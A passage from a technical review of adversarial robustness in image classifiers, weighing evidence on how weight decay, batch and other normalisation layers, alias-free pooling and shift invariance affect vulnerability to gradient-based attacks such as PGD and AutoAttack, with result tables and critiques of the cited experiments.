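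They then repeated the test on a network with two hidden layers of ReLUs, with and without batch normalisation on one of these layers. They reused the values of λ from the linear model. The attack took 100 small steps along the sign of the gradient, again with a budget of 0.1.

| Image width | Weight decay λ | Clean accuracy, no batch normalisation | Clean accuracy, batch normalisation | Robust accuracy, no batch normalisation | Robust accuracy, batch normalisation |
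|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | none | 97.95% | 97.88% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| 56 | none | 98.19% | 98.22% | 53.2% | 8.6% |
| 84 | none | 98.27% | 98.28% | 47.6% | 6.1% |
| 56 | 0.01 | 97.62% | 96.23% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 0.0225 | 96.99% | 93.30% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Without weight decay, robust accuracy fell as the digits grew. With weight decay, it was much higher and almost the same at widths 56 and 84. No network with weight decay was trained at width 28, so the evidence for a flat trend comes from only two sizes.

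Weight decay also reduces clean accuracy more than it did for the linear model. At width 84 and without batch normalisation, it raised the clean error from 1.73% to 3.01%. Galloway and colleagues say the method works with "little to no trade-off", but elsewhere in the paper they call a 1.69-point increase in error substantial for MNIST.

The hidden layers had half as many units as the picture had pixels, so the networks for larger pictures were also much larger, but Galloway and colleagues report the same trends with layers of constant width. The attack is a more serious concern. Each step changed a pixel value by 0.001, so 100 steps reach the budget of 0.1 only if they all go in the same direction. A stronger attack might have found more adversarial examples, so the 87.9% is probably somewhat too high.

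In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a related penalty, on the absolute values of the first layer's weights, without success. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training error stayed above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. They argued that such a penalty overestimates what an attacker can do, especially in deep networks, and that, unlike adversarial training, it keeps applying once the margin is wide enough. Their penalty differs from ordinary weight decay, so the two results do not conflict directly, but the drop in clean accuracy at width 84 is the kind of harm they had in mind.

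Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already removed the dependence on image size with PGD training. Galloway and colleagues prefer weight decay because it needs no attack during training and no choice of ε. They also worry that training against small changes can make a network ignore changes that alter the correct answer. On 100 digits modified so that the correct answer changed, their models with weight decay gave the new answer 86% of the time, against 74% for those with batch normalisation. The sample is small, and the comparison does not include adversarial training.

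### Is batch normalisation the confounder?

The results for the two-layer network do not support the claim that batch normalisation preserves the size effect during training. Without weight decay, robust accuracy fell as the digits grew, with or without batch normalisation. Accuracy that starts at 22.9% has little room to fall, so the loss better measures how fast vulnerability grew. From width 28 to width 84, the loss under attack grew by a factor of about 2.2 without batch normalisation and 2.3 with it. Batch normalisation made the network much more vulnerable at every size but hardly affected how vulnerability grew with size. The linear model had no batch normalisation and showed the strongest size effect of the three.

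Weight decay, however, flattened the trend in both versions of the network. It worked even with batch normalisation, which cancels any change in the scale of the weights before it, because only one hidden layer was normalised and weight decay could still limit the scale of the others. Galloway and colleagues note that engineers rarely normalise the last layer, so weight decay should still work this way, though more weakly, in most networks.

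The effect of image size in these experiments therefore comes from training without enough weight decay. This is good evidence for the regularisation side, but removing batch normalisation, an architectural change, also greatly improved robustness. At width 84, removing it raised robust accuracy by 41.5 points without weight decay and by 22.8 points with it. Adding weight decay raised robust accuracy by 40.3 points without batch normalisation and by 59.0 points with it. The most robust network needed both changes, and neither required a new kind of layer.

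Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment may still have been confounded, because batch normalisation could have weakened any restraint weight decay provided in their convolutional networks. Testing this would require training the same convolutional design with and without batch normalisation on their enlarged CIFAR-10 images, using several values of λ at each image size. Galloway and colleagues did not run that experiment.

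### Does the result extend to photographs?

Enlarged digits are an easy case for weight decay because a linear model's sensitivity to differences between the copies of a pixel comes only from its random initialisation.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, study a harder case. Their data also vary mainly in a few dimensions of a much larger space, but each cluster of examples has its own small random shift that extends into all the other dimensions. The shift helps identify the cluster and therefore the label, so training builds weights that respond to it. For two-layer ReLU networks without normalisation, trained to convergence, they prove that the change per input value needed for an attack shrinks towards zero as the number of extra dimensions grows. The proof does not depend on the starting weights.

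In their simulations with 100 informative dimensions, weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust, and attacks through the extra dimensions worked about as well as before. One likely reason is that long training without weight decay already favours solutions whose weights are small for the margin they achieve, and mild weight decay favours the same solutions. Stronger decay might improve robustness more, but it could also lower clean accuracy.

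Another experiment by Haldar and colleagues suggests that the scale of the loss is only part of the explanation. They added a grey border to MNIST images, which makes the images larger without changing the distances between them. Weight decay has no stretched margin to correct in this case, yet their convolutional networks became easier to attack as the border widened. The border pixels are the same in every image, so their weights act as an extra constant during training, but an attacker can change those pixels.

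Photographs are probably closer to this harder case than to enlarged digits, because their fine detail carries some information about the class. Haldar and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. All the networks reached about 99% clean accuracy, but those trained on larger images were easier to attack.

Larger inputs can sometimes raise robust accuracy, however. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) varied only the size of the test images given to adversarially trained networks. All the networks were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, above the size used in training. Clean accuracy also rose, which allows higher robust accuracy, but at larger perturbation budgets the stronger attacks outweighed this gain.

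There is better evidence that weight decay helps robustness on photographs in general. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared several values of λ for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. A value of 0.0005 gave higher robust accuracy than 0.0001 or 0.0002, even when clean accuracy was the same. The paper did not vary image size, and its values are at least 20 times smaller than those Galloway and colleagues used. If λ had to grow in proportion to the number of pixels, a value of 0.0005 for images 32 pixels a side would become about 0.025 at 224 pixels a side. It is not known whether a deep network can still learn to classify photographs accurately with that much weight decay.

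No published study appears to have repeated the weight-decay experiment on natural high-resolution photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues were well placed to do so with their 192 networks, but they varied neither weight decay nor normalisation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do not seem to have answered the reply, and the conference version of their paper, also from 2019, does not cite it.

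## Does batch normalisation make networks vulnerable?

Galloway and colleagues found that batch-normalising one hidden layer lowered robust accuracy by more than 40 percentage points in networks trained on digits without weight decay. The drop was smaller but still substantial on photographs. Later studies confirmed that batch normalisation reduces robustness in networks trained on clean images, but they disagreed about the cause, and the effect can disappear under adversarial training.

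### Paired networks

Galloway and colleagues trained convolutional networks with and without batch normalisation in the standard way, then attacked them with 20 steps of ℓ∞ PGD. They used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.03 on rescaled images is only about 2/255 of the pixel range. The table gives all budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Network and data | Budget | Clean accuracy without the layer | Clean accuracy with it | Robust accuracy without the layer | Robust accuracy with it |
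|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| VGG8, SVHN | 3.8 | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet (top 5) | 0.6 | 88.6% | 89.8% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet (top 5) | 0.6 | 90.9% | 91.8% | 34.2% | 24.5% |

In the ImageNet figures, an answer is correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Across four VGG pairs, adding batch normalisation lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 11 points on this measure, and by 2.4 to 4.2 points when only the top answer counted. The residual network described as having no batch normalisation still has one such layer, just before the classifier. It relies on Fixup, a way of choosing starting weights that lets deep residual networks train with little or no normalisation.

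These budgets are tiny, and the ImageNet attack changes each pixel value by less than one intensity level. At larger budgets, networks with standard training have almost no robustness for batch normalisation to remove. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found that four ImageNet networks without the layer kept at most 2.2% robust accuracy under PGD at 1/255. Batch normalisation therefore reduces the robustness of networks that fail at 8/255 even without it.

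The result holds up well within that range. Batch-normalised networks tolerate higher learning rates, so Galloway and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison, giving these networks a starting rate ten times higher and training both versions for longer. VGG8 still had 55.6% robust accuracy without batch normalisation and 40.6% with it. They also doubled the number of attack steps on a deeper batch-normalised network, which lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

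Benz and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy in the attack with a loss that compares the true class's score with the highest score among the other classes. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss does not shrink towards zero when the network is very confident. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, ResNet-50's robust accuracy under ordinary PGD was 49.3% without batch normalisation and 36.4% with it. With the other loss, the figures were 49.2% and 36.6%.

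A weak attack can reverse this result and make batch normalisation look protective. When Benz and colleagues attacked VGG16 with a single gradient step of 4/255, it kept 51.3% accuracy with batch normalisation and 23.3% without it. They had found that the input gradient changes direction more quickly around an image in batch-normalised networks, so a single long step is more likely to fail. Weak attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the harm seen under PGD.

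Galloway and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by making adversarial examples on one ImageNet network and testing them on others, but this check is less convincing. Examples from a plain VGG-11 lowered the accuracy of batch-normalised networks more than examples from a batch-normalised VGG-11 lowered that of plain ones. However, the plain VGG-11's examples were more effective against every deeper network, with or without batch normalisation. With the source held fixed, the results are mixed. The deeper batch-normalised networks were 5 to 6 points more accurate than the plain ones on examples from the plain VGG-11, but 6 to 13 points less accurate on examples from the batch-normalised VGG-11.

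The paired comparisons also don't settle the role of weight decay. Benz and colleagues used the same value, 0.0005, for both versions of their CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, but the same penalty constrains a plain network more than a batch-normalised one. Factors other than batch normalisation also affect robustness. In the ImageNet test by Galloway and colleagues, a batch-normalised DenseNet was more robust than three of the four plain VGG networks.

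### How could a normalisation layer do this?

Because μ and σ² are fixed after training, batch normalisation then multiplies each unit by the constant factor

$$m = \frac{a}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}$$

and adds a constant. A unit with a = 1 and σ = 0.1 has its differences stretched about tenfold. But in a network such as VGG, a weighted sum comes directly before each of these layers. We could multiply the weights of that sum by m, adjust its constant and delete the layer, and every output would stay the same. The finished network is therefore an ordinary VGG with particular weights. Batch normalisation does not let it compute anything that a plain VGG could not, so the harm has to come from the weights that training finds.

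Galloway and colleagues connect their results with a proof by Yang and colleagues that gradients grow exponentially with depth when many batch normalisation layers are stacked. For example, if each layer enlarged the gradient by 20%, twenty layers would enlarge it 38-fold. Galloway's group trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST and found that, as the theory predicts, the batch-normalised ones became untrainable at around 40 layers.

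This account explains why very deep networks fail to train, but it explains the vulnerability poorly. A single batch-normalised layer caused severe harm in the digit network, where the effect could not compound across layers. Exponential growth should also widen the gap as networks get deeper, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment with the higher learning rate, the gap was 15 points for VGG networks with 8 layers, 10 for those with 11 and 12 for those with 13. Batch-normalised networks with 19 layers were slightly more robust than those with 13.

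Benz and colleagues assume that a network learns many features, each a number computed from the picture that is correlated with the correct class. A feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget, and fragile otherwise. Fine texture might be fragile, for example, and overall shape robust. Batch normalisation makes networks train better, and they conjecture that much of the improvement comes from fragile features that a network without it would miss.

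They tested this by training a ResNet-18 with and without batch normalisation on data in which only fragile features were informative. They made the data by attacking each picture until a standard network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then using that class as the label, so the labels look wrong to a person. The network without batch normalisation never did better than chance on these data, while the one with it began to learn after about 25 epochs.

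In a second dataset, each picture contained robust features of one class and fragile features of another, so the network's predictions on ordinary pictures showed which features it had learned to use. The network without batch normalisation relied on the robust features throughout training. The batch-normalised network learned the robust features first, and accuracy based on them peaked at around 80% within a few passes through the data, but it then largely switched to the fragile ones.

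These experiments are the best evidence for any of the proposed mechanisms, since they show a change in what the network learns. However, Benz and colleagues used the same training settings with and without the layer. Plain networks often need a lower learning rate, so unsuitable settings may explain why a plain network learns nothing from fragile features. Benz and colleagues also leave open why normalisation favours fragile features, which they consider closely tied to the unsettled question of why normalisation helps training.

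**Outdated statistics.** Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute the vulnerability to batch normalisation's stored averages. Training computes μ and σ² from clean pictures, but an attack shifts the values inside the network, so the stored statistics no longer match them. To test this, they replaced a trained ResNet-20's stored statistics with ones computed from the batch of 128 attacked pictures under test. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 5/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. VGG16's accuracy under PGD rose by only 4 points.

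The substitution also changes the problem for the attacker, because the prediction for each picture now depends on 127 others. An attack computed with the stored statistics would target a different network from the one being tested. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (Walter, Stutz and Schiele, 2022) avoids this complication in a similar experiment by passing attacked pictures through a trained ResNet-20, storing the new statistics and keeping them fixed. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 stayed below 1%, and the new statistics brought no improvement at smaller budgets either. If outdated statistics were the main cause of the vulnerability, updating them should have helped.

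Awais and colleagues designed a replacement layer, RobustNorm, around their hypothesis. It subtracts the mean as before but divides by a power of the range r, the difference between the largest and smallest values in the batch:

$$\tilde h = \frac{h-\mu}{r^{\,p}}, \qquad p = 0.2 .$$

After standard training on CIFAR-10, a 38-layer ResNet with RobustNorm had 72.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 20.8% with batch normalisation. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which solves a different optimisation problem, the accuracies were 29.2% and 12.7%. Such high robustness would be remarkable without adversarial training, and gradient masking is at least as likely an explanation as real robustness, because every attack in the comparison uses gradients and there are no results from a gradient-free attack or AutoAttack.

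### Do other normalisation layers do the same?

Transformers, the attention-based networks that now compete with convolutional ones in vision, use layer normalisation. It computes the mean and variance over the units of a layer separately for each picture. Group normalisation does this within groups of channels (the feature maps that a convolution produces), and instance normalisation does it within each channel. None of these methods computes statistics across the pictures in a batch or stores them for later use.

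Benz and colleagues put each of them into convolutional networks, used standard training, and measured robust accuracy against PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale.

| Network and data | No normalisation | Batch | Layer | Group | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, SVHN | 62.2% | 52.9% | 59.6% | 59.5% | 47.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 28.6% | 28.9% | 26.7% | 13.4% |
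| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30.4% | 16.8% | 19.7% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.0% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 20.3% | 13.7% |

Every normalised network was less robust than its plain counterpart, and on average layer normalisation did about as much harm as batch normalisation. This is further evidence against stored statistics as the main cause, and against any explanation that depends on mixing the images in a batch.

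Awais and colleagues got a different result with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD was 30.1% with layer normalisation, 29.0% with no normalisation and 23.8% with batch normalisation. But the network with no normalisation may not have trained properly, since its clean accuracy was only 82.9%, compared with 89.4% for layer normalisation. Their Fixup network, which also lacks normalisation, trained much better and reached 91.4% clean accuracy and 39.0% under PGD. If the Fixup network is used as the baseline, layer normalisation lowers robustness in both studies, but the studies still differ on whether it lowers it less than batch normalisation does.

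It is unclear how far this carries over to transformers, because the networks in both comparisons were convolutional and transformers combine layer normalisation with attention. After training, layer normalisation still computes its mean and variance from each picture, so we cannot absorb it into the neighbouring weights as we can with batch normalisation, and an attacker can change these statistics along with the values. It also stretches differences more for pictures whose units vary little in a given layer. Layer normalisation therefore lets a network compute functions that a plain network of the same shape cannot, and its effect on robustness could come from the layer itself as well as from training.

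### What changes under adversarial training?

When Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on attacked pictures only, as Mądry and colleagues recommend, batch normalisation had no visible effect on its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They report similar trends for layer, group and instance normalisation. Their explanation is that such training discards fragile features, so it no longer matters whether a layer makes them easier to learn. The test was mild, with ten steps of PGD at half the training budget on 1,000 pictures. A stronger test might reveal a small difference, but this one would have revealed a gap like the one after standard training.

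Many researchers train on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures instead, to preserve clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that batch normalisation could seriously reduce robustness under this mixed training. They trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, and tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD. Training on an equal mixture gave 20.9% robust accuracy, compared with 39.2% for training on attacked pictures alone. Both figures look high for ImageNet because the attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

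Xie and Yuille's explanation is that clean and attacked pictures produce different statistics inside the network, and the average of the two fits neither. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) had already proposed addressing this with a second set of batch normalisation layers, used only for attacked pictures, while all other weights stay shared. With this change, mixed training reached 38.3% robust accuracy. Group normalisation, which needs no batch statistics, reached 39.0% and had better clean accuracy, 67.5% against 64.4%.

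Using two sets of layers creates a practical problem, because nobody knows at test time whether a picture has been attacked. If the network uses the set for clean pictures, it has 79.3% clean accuracy but loses the robustness. If it uses the other set, it does hardly better than a network trained on attacked pictures alone, which had 62.3% clean accuracy. The original problem also occurs only in some settings. Xie and Yuille report that it did not arise on ImageNet at 8/255, and that others had trained robust networks on mixtures of clean and attacked pictures for smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10.

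Later work cast doubt on the explanation too. A second set of layers duplicates both the statistics and the learned parameters (the scale a and the offset b). *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) showed that networks with shared statistics but a separate scale and offset for attacked pictures achieved high clean and robust accuracy. When everything was shared, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training, whether the network used batch, layer or group normalisation. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, 2024) likewise found that separate parameters matter more than separate statistics, and that the gap between clean and attacked pictures is smaller than Xie and Yuille's account suggests.

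In a related case, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) used separate normalisation layers for simple and complex alterations of the training pictures. Separating either the statistics or the parameters worked, and separating both worked best. Together, these results suggest that a network trained on two kinds of picture benefits from a few separate parameters for each, and that normalisation layers are a convenient place to put them.

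The collapse with group normalisation contradicts Xie and Yuille's 39.0%, perhaps partly because of the attack used in training. Xie and Yuille used 30 steps, and when they cut this to five, their network with shared batch normalisation lost almost all its robustness to the long test attack. The later result matters more for transformers because it shows that replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation does not by itself make mixed training safe.

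### Training without normalisation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed batch normalisation from the network. Their method, NoFrost, uses a ResNet variant that standardises each unit's weights to mean zero and a fixed variance instead of normalising its activations. They trained on equal parts clean and adversarial ImageNet images, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and tested with 20-step PGD and a shortened AutoAttack that keeps only two gradient-based attacks.

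| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | PGD | Shortened AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, batch normalisation | 76.1% | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| Mixed training, batch normalisation | 59.3% | 13.6% | 6.2% |
| TRADES, batch normalisation | 49.3% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| NoFrost | 74.1% | 22.5% | 9.4% |

The gain in clean accuracy is large. The gain in robustness shrinks from 9 points to 3 under the stronger attack, and the network classifies fewer than one in ten attacked pictures correctly, so it is not robust in any practical sense. With a smaller ResNet, NoFrost led mixed training with batch normalisation by only 1.3 points under AutoAttack.

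Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to the removal of mixed statistics, but their results give this limited support. Instance normalisation also avoids mixed statistics, yet in the smaller ResNet it improved accuracy under PGD by only half a point over batch normalisation, compared with 1.7 points for NoFrost. Xie and Yuille had also seen no problem with mixtures at the same budget of 8/255, although they used a much deeper network and a longer training attack. The constraint on the weights may account for part of the gain. If so, NoFrost is as much a new form of regularisation as the removal of a layer. The comparisons also omit ordinary adversarial training on attacked pictures alone, where Benz and colleagues found no harm from batch normalisation.

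### Training only the normalisation layers

If batch normalisation makes a network fragile by amplifying fragile features, the same layers should also be able to weaken those features. Walter and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with standard training. They froze the convolutions and used adversarial training at 8/255 to adjust only the scale and offset of the batch normalisation layers, which make up 0.15% of the network's parameters. The layers' stored statistics updated as usual. They tested the network with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

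Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 29.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.9% to 70.3%. The average of the factor m dropped in most layers, which Walter and colleagues interpret as the network switching off some fragile features. The statistics and parameters had to change together, since using the new parameters with the old statistics gave 14.7% robust accuracy and ruined clean accuracy.

The features from standard training were essential. When Walter and colleagues left the convolutions at their random starting values and adversarially trained only the normalisation layers, robust accuracy was 2.0%. A standardly trained network therefore already contains features that can support some robustness, and training the normalisation layers with a different objective can bring them out, even though Galloway and colleagues blame those layers for vulnerability. But full adversarial training of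 the same design reached 41.6% robust accuracy with 82.3% clean accuracy, and the additional 12 points of robust accuracy required new features in the convolutions.

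## Do pooling layers and other new components make networks robust?

Unlike batch normalisation, which rescales values but keeps them all, pooling layers discard some values and might remove an attacker's changes in the process. Most image classifiers halve the width and height of their internal feature maps several times between the input image and the class scores. A strided convolution does this by computing only every second output in each direction. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, and average pooling keeps the block's mean.

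### Why averaging should shrink the gradient

The √d theorem of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues covers strided convolutions, so striding alone gives no protection. Average pooling falls outside the theorem because its weights are fixed. In the theorem's proof, each neuron with k inputs contributes a factor of 1/k to the squared derivative of a class score. A unit that averages a values gives each a weight of exactly 1/a, and the square of that is 1/a². Each averaging layer therefore makes the squared derivative smaller by an extra factor of a. With n such layers, averaging a₁, …, aₙ units without overlap, the derivative of a class score f with respect to one colour value x scales as

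$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right| \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d\,a_1 a_2\cdots a_n}} .$$

A 2 × 2 pooling layer averages four units, so three such layers should shrink the gradient by √(4 × 4 × 4) = 8. If averaging alone reduced the picture to one value per channel, the product of the aᵢ would be about d and a typical derivative about 1/d. The damage from an ℓ∞ attack would then not depend on image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write that such a network would be "completely robust", but the theorem shows only that the damage would not grow with image size.

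They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks for each of three downsampling methods: striding, max pooling and average pooling. Every network had six convolutions with 2 × 2 downsampling after every second one, and the three types differed only in the downsampling method. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for all three. The networks with average pooling were more robust than the others, but by less than the theorem predicts. The gradients of the average-pooling networks grew about tenfold during training, which did not happen with striding. They don't name an attack when describing this test, but they used PGD with very small budgets in their main experiments.

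Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do not explain why the gradients grow. Batch normalisation may account for part of the growth, since all these networks had it after every convolution. Averaging reduces the spread of the values that reach the next convolution, and batch normalisation then divides by that spread, which undoes the reduction. Before training, the layer's stored statistics usually have default values that do not change the scale, so the effect would appear only once training has begun.

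A network can also have small gradients without being robust. Dividing all of its class scores by 8 divides its gradients by 8, but the same adversarial examples still fool the network. Averaging helps only if it shrinks the attacker's changes more than the differences between classes. It may well do so on photographs, where neighbouring values are similar and change little when averaged, while fine patterns cancel out.

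### Aliasing

If an attacker adds the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 to a row of values, a layer that keeps every second value turns the pattern into +1, +1, which looks like uniform brightening, while a layer that averages neighbouring pairs reduces it to 0, 0. The first result is an example of aliasing, in which a fine pattern sampled too rarely becomes indistinguishable from a coarse one. Signal-processing engineers avoid aliasing by using a low-pass filter to blur away fine patterns before they discard samples. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) describes average pooling in early networks as a rudimentary low-pass filter. Max pooling later replaced average pooling because it gave better clean accuracy.

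Richard Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed that max pooling and blurring are compatible. Max pooling with blocks of two turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one place changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang split the layer into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result, and put a small blur between them. With the blur, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together.

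On ImageNet this layer, BlurPool, raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the filter. It also made the network up to 2.1 points more likely to give the same answer for two shifted copies of a picture. Zhang measured stability under shifts and under corruptions such as noise and blur. Such changes are not chosen to defeat a particular network, so the results are weak evidence about robustness to adversarial examples.

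A small blur reduces aliasing but does not remove it. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) removed it entirely in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*. Their layer uses a Fourier transform to convert each feature map into a sum of waves, deletes every wave too fine for the smaller map to represent, and converts the rest back. It has no parameters to learn or tune. They had earlier found that adversarially robust networks show less aliasing than fragile ones, but this correlation does not establish which causes the other.

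### Alias-free pooling under standard training

With standard training, the layer changes little. On CIFAR-10, Grabinski and colleagues attacked an 18-layer residual network using PGD with perturbations of up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. Replacing ordinary downsampling with their layer raised robust accuracy from 7.2% to 10.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 94.7%. They call the difference marginal and conclude that removing aliasing is not enough on its own.

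In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, some of the same researchers (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) repeated the comparison on more networks. They point out that deleting waves above a sharp cut-off leaves ripples around edges in the picture, so their revised layer, ASAP, fades the waves out gradually. The table gives average robust accuracy over five training runs on CIFAR-10, under the adaptive version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. The figures are so high for standard training that they imply a very small attack budget.

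| Network | Ordinary downsampling | FrequencyLowCut | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.5% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.4% | 66.3% | 71.2% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 68.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 75.6% | 77.7% | 78.2% |

FrequencyLowCut pooling made two networks more robust and two less robust, each by about two or three points. ASAP did better, but one network was still slightly less robust with it than with ordinary downsampling. Aliasing therefore explains at most a small part of the vulnerability that remains after standard training.

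### Alias-free pooling under adversarial training

The layer makes a large difference to one fast form of adversarial training. Running many steps of PGD on every training picture is slow, so some researchers use a single step as large as the whole perturbation budget. This often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its robustness to stronger attacks. Grabinski and colleagues trained networks this way on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget.

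| Downsampling | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, wide ResNet | AutoAttack, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, training stopped early | 82.9% | 3.8% | 82.3% | 28.5% |
| BlurPool | 86.2% | 0.1% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| FrequencyLowCut | 84.8% | 36.7% | 84.9% | 38.4% |

The ordinary ResNet-18 classified 90.4% of pictures correctly under the one-step attack, so it would have seemed very robust if tested with that attack alone. BlurPool, which reduces aliasing but does not eliminate it, did not prevent the collapse. Either aliasing must be removed completely, or deleting fine detail helps for some other reason. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, no network collapsed, and the layer's advantage over ordinary downsampling shrank to 4.3 points (15.4% against 11.1%).

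The layer mainly saves training time. One pass through the training data took 35 seconds with it, compared with 115 for multi-step PGD and 219 for TRADES. But both slower methods produced more robust networks with ordinary downsampling, reaching 40.4% and 46.9% robust accuracy against 38.4% with the layer. The paper labels these three figures AutoAttack, although the 38.4% matches its PGD result for the same network. On ImageNet at 4/255, one-step training with the layer reached 27.3% robust accuracy, about one point above an earlier fast method and almost eight below the best multi-step method in the comparison.

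The results on CINIC-10, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, are implausible. The network with FrequencyLowCut pooling had 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 36.3% under PGD at the same budget. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack is less effective on this dataset. But AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, so a fault in the test seems at least as likely.

Regularisation can also address catastrophic overfitting. Grabinski and colleagues cite GradAlign, a penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed to prevent it without changing any layer. The success of a new pooling layer therefore doesn't show that the old layers were the only cause.

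### Can shift invariance do harm?

BlurPool makes a network's answer depend less on where an object appears in the picture. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this property can make networks less robust. Their simplest example has two pictures with grey backgrounds (coded as 0), one containing a single white dot (1) and the other a single black dot (−1). An ordinary linear classifier can separate them so that an attacker has to move either picture an ℓ2 distance of 1 to change the answer.

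Singla and colleagues then require the classifier to give the same answer wherever the dot appears. They prove that the most robust linear classifier of this kind weights every pixel equally, so it responds only to total brightness. An attacker can therefore cancel the dot's contribution by darkening all d pixels of the white-dot picture by 1/d, a change with an ℓ2 length of 1/√d. For a picture of 28 × 28 pixels, this length is 1/28, and each pixel changes by about 0.0013. They prove the same result for an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions at the end.

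The example also shows why small gradients are not enough for robustness. A classifier that outputs the mean of all d pixels has a gradient of length 1/√d, which shrinks as pictures get larger. But the white-dot picture's score is only 1/d. The distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the gradient, so it is 1/√d and shrinks too.

Their best experiment varies little besides shift invariance. They trained networks with one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as an MNIST digit, and changed only how far the filters could slide past the edge of the image, which wrapped around. With no sliding, the network is fully connected, and it gave shifted copies of a digit the same label 18% of the time. With the most sliding, the network did so 98% of the time. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to ten-step PGD attacks.

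Their comparisons of larger networks are weaker evidence. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, is less shift-invariant and more robust than its successors on ImageNet, but it also differs from them in many other ways, including depth and accuracy. The same problem affects their finding that attention-based networks were more robust than convolutional ones. None of these experiments used adversarial training.

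Shift invariance does not always reduce robustness. Singla and colleagues built an artificial dataset from waves of different frequencies, in which shifting an example yields only mixtures of waves that already belong to its class. On this dataset, the shift-invariant network was more robust than the fully connected one. With Grabinski and colleagues' layer, agreement between shifted copies rose from 86.5% to 94.5%, and the network became slightly more robust under standard training. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) also notes that a network can be shift-invariant without an anti-aliasing filter, so shift invariance and anti-aliasing need separate tests.

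### How gradient masking misled early tests

Some researchers have proposed components as defences that work without adversarial training. Early claims of this kind, around 2017 and 2018, relied mostly on tests with attacks that follow the input gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sorted the causes of gradient masking into three kinds. A component may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may behave randomly, so that each gradient describes a slightly different network. Or its computation may be so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

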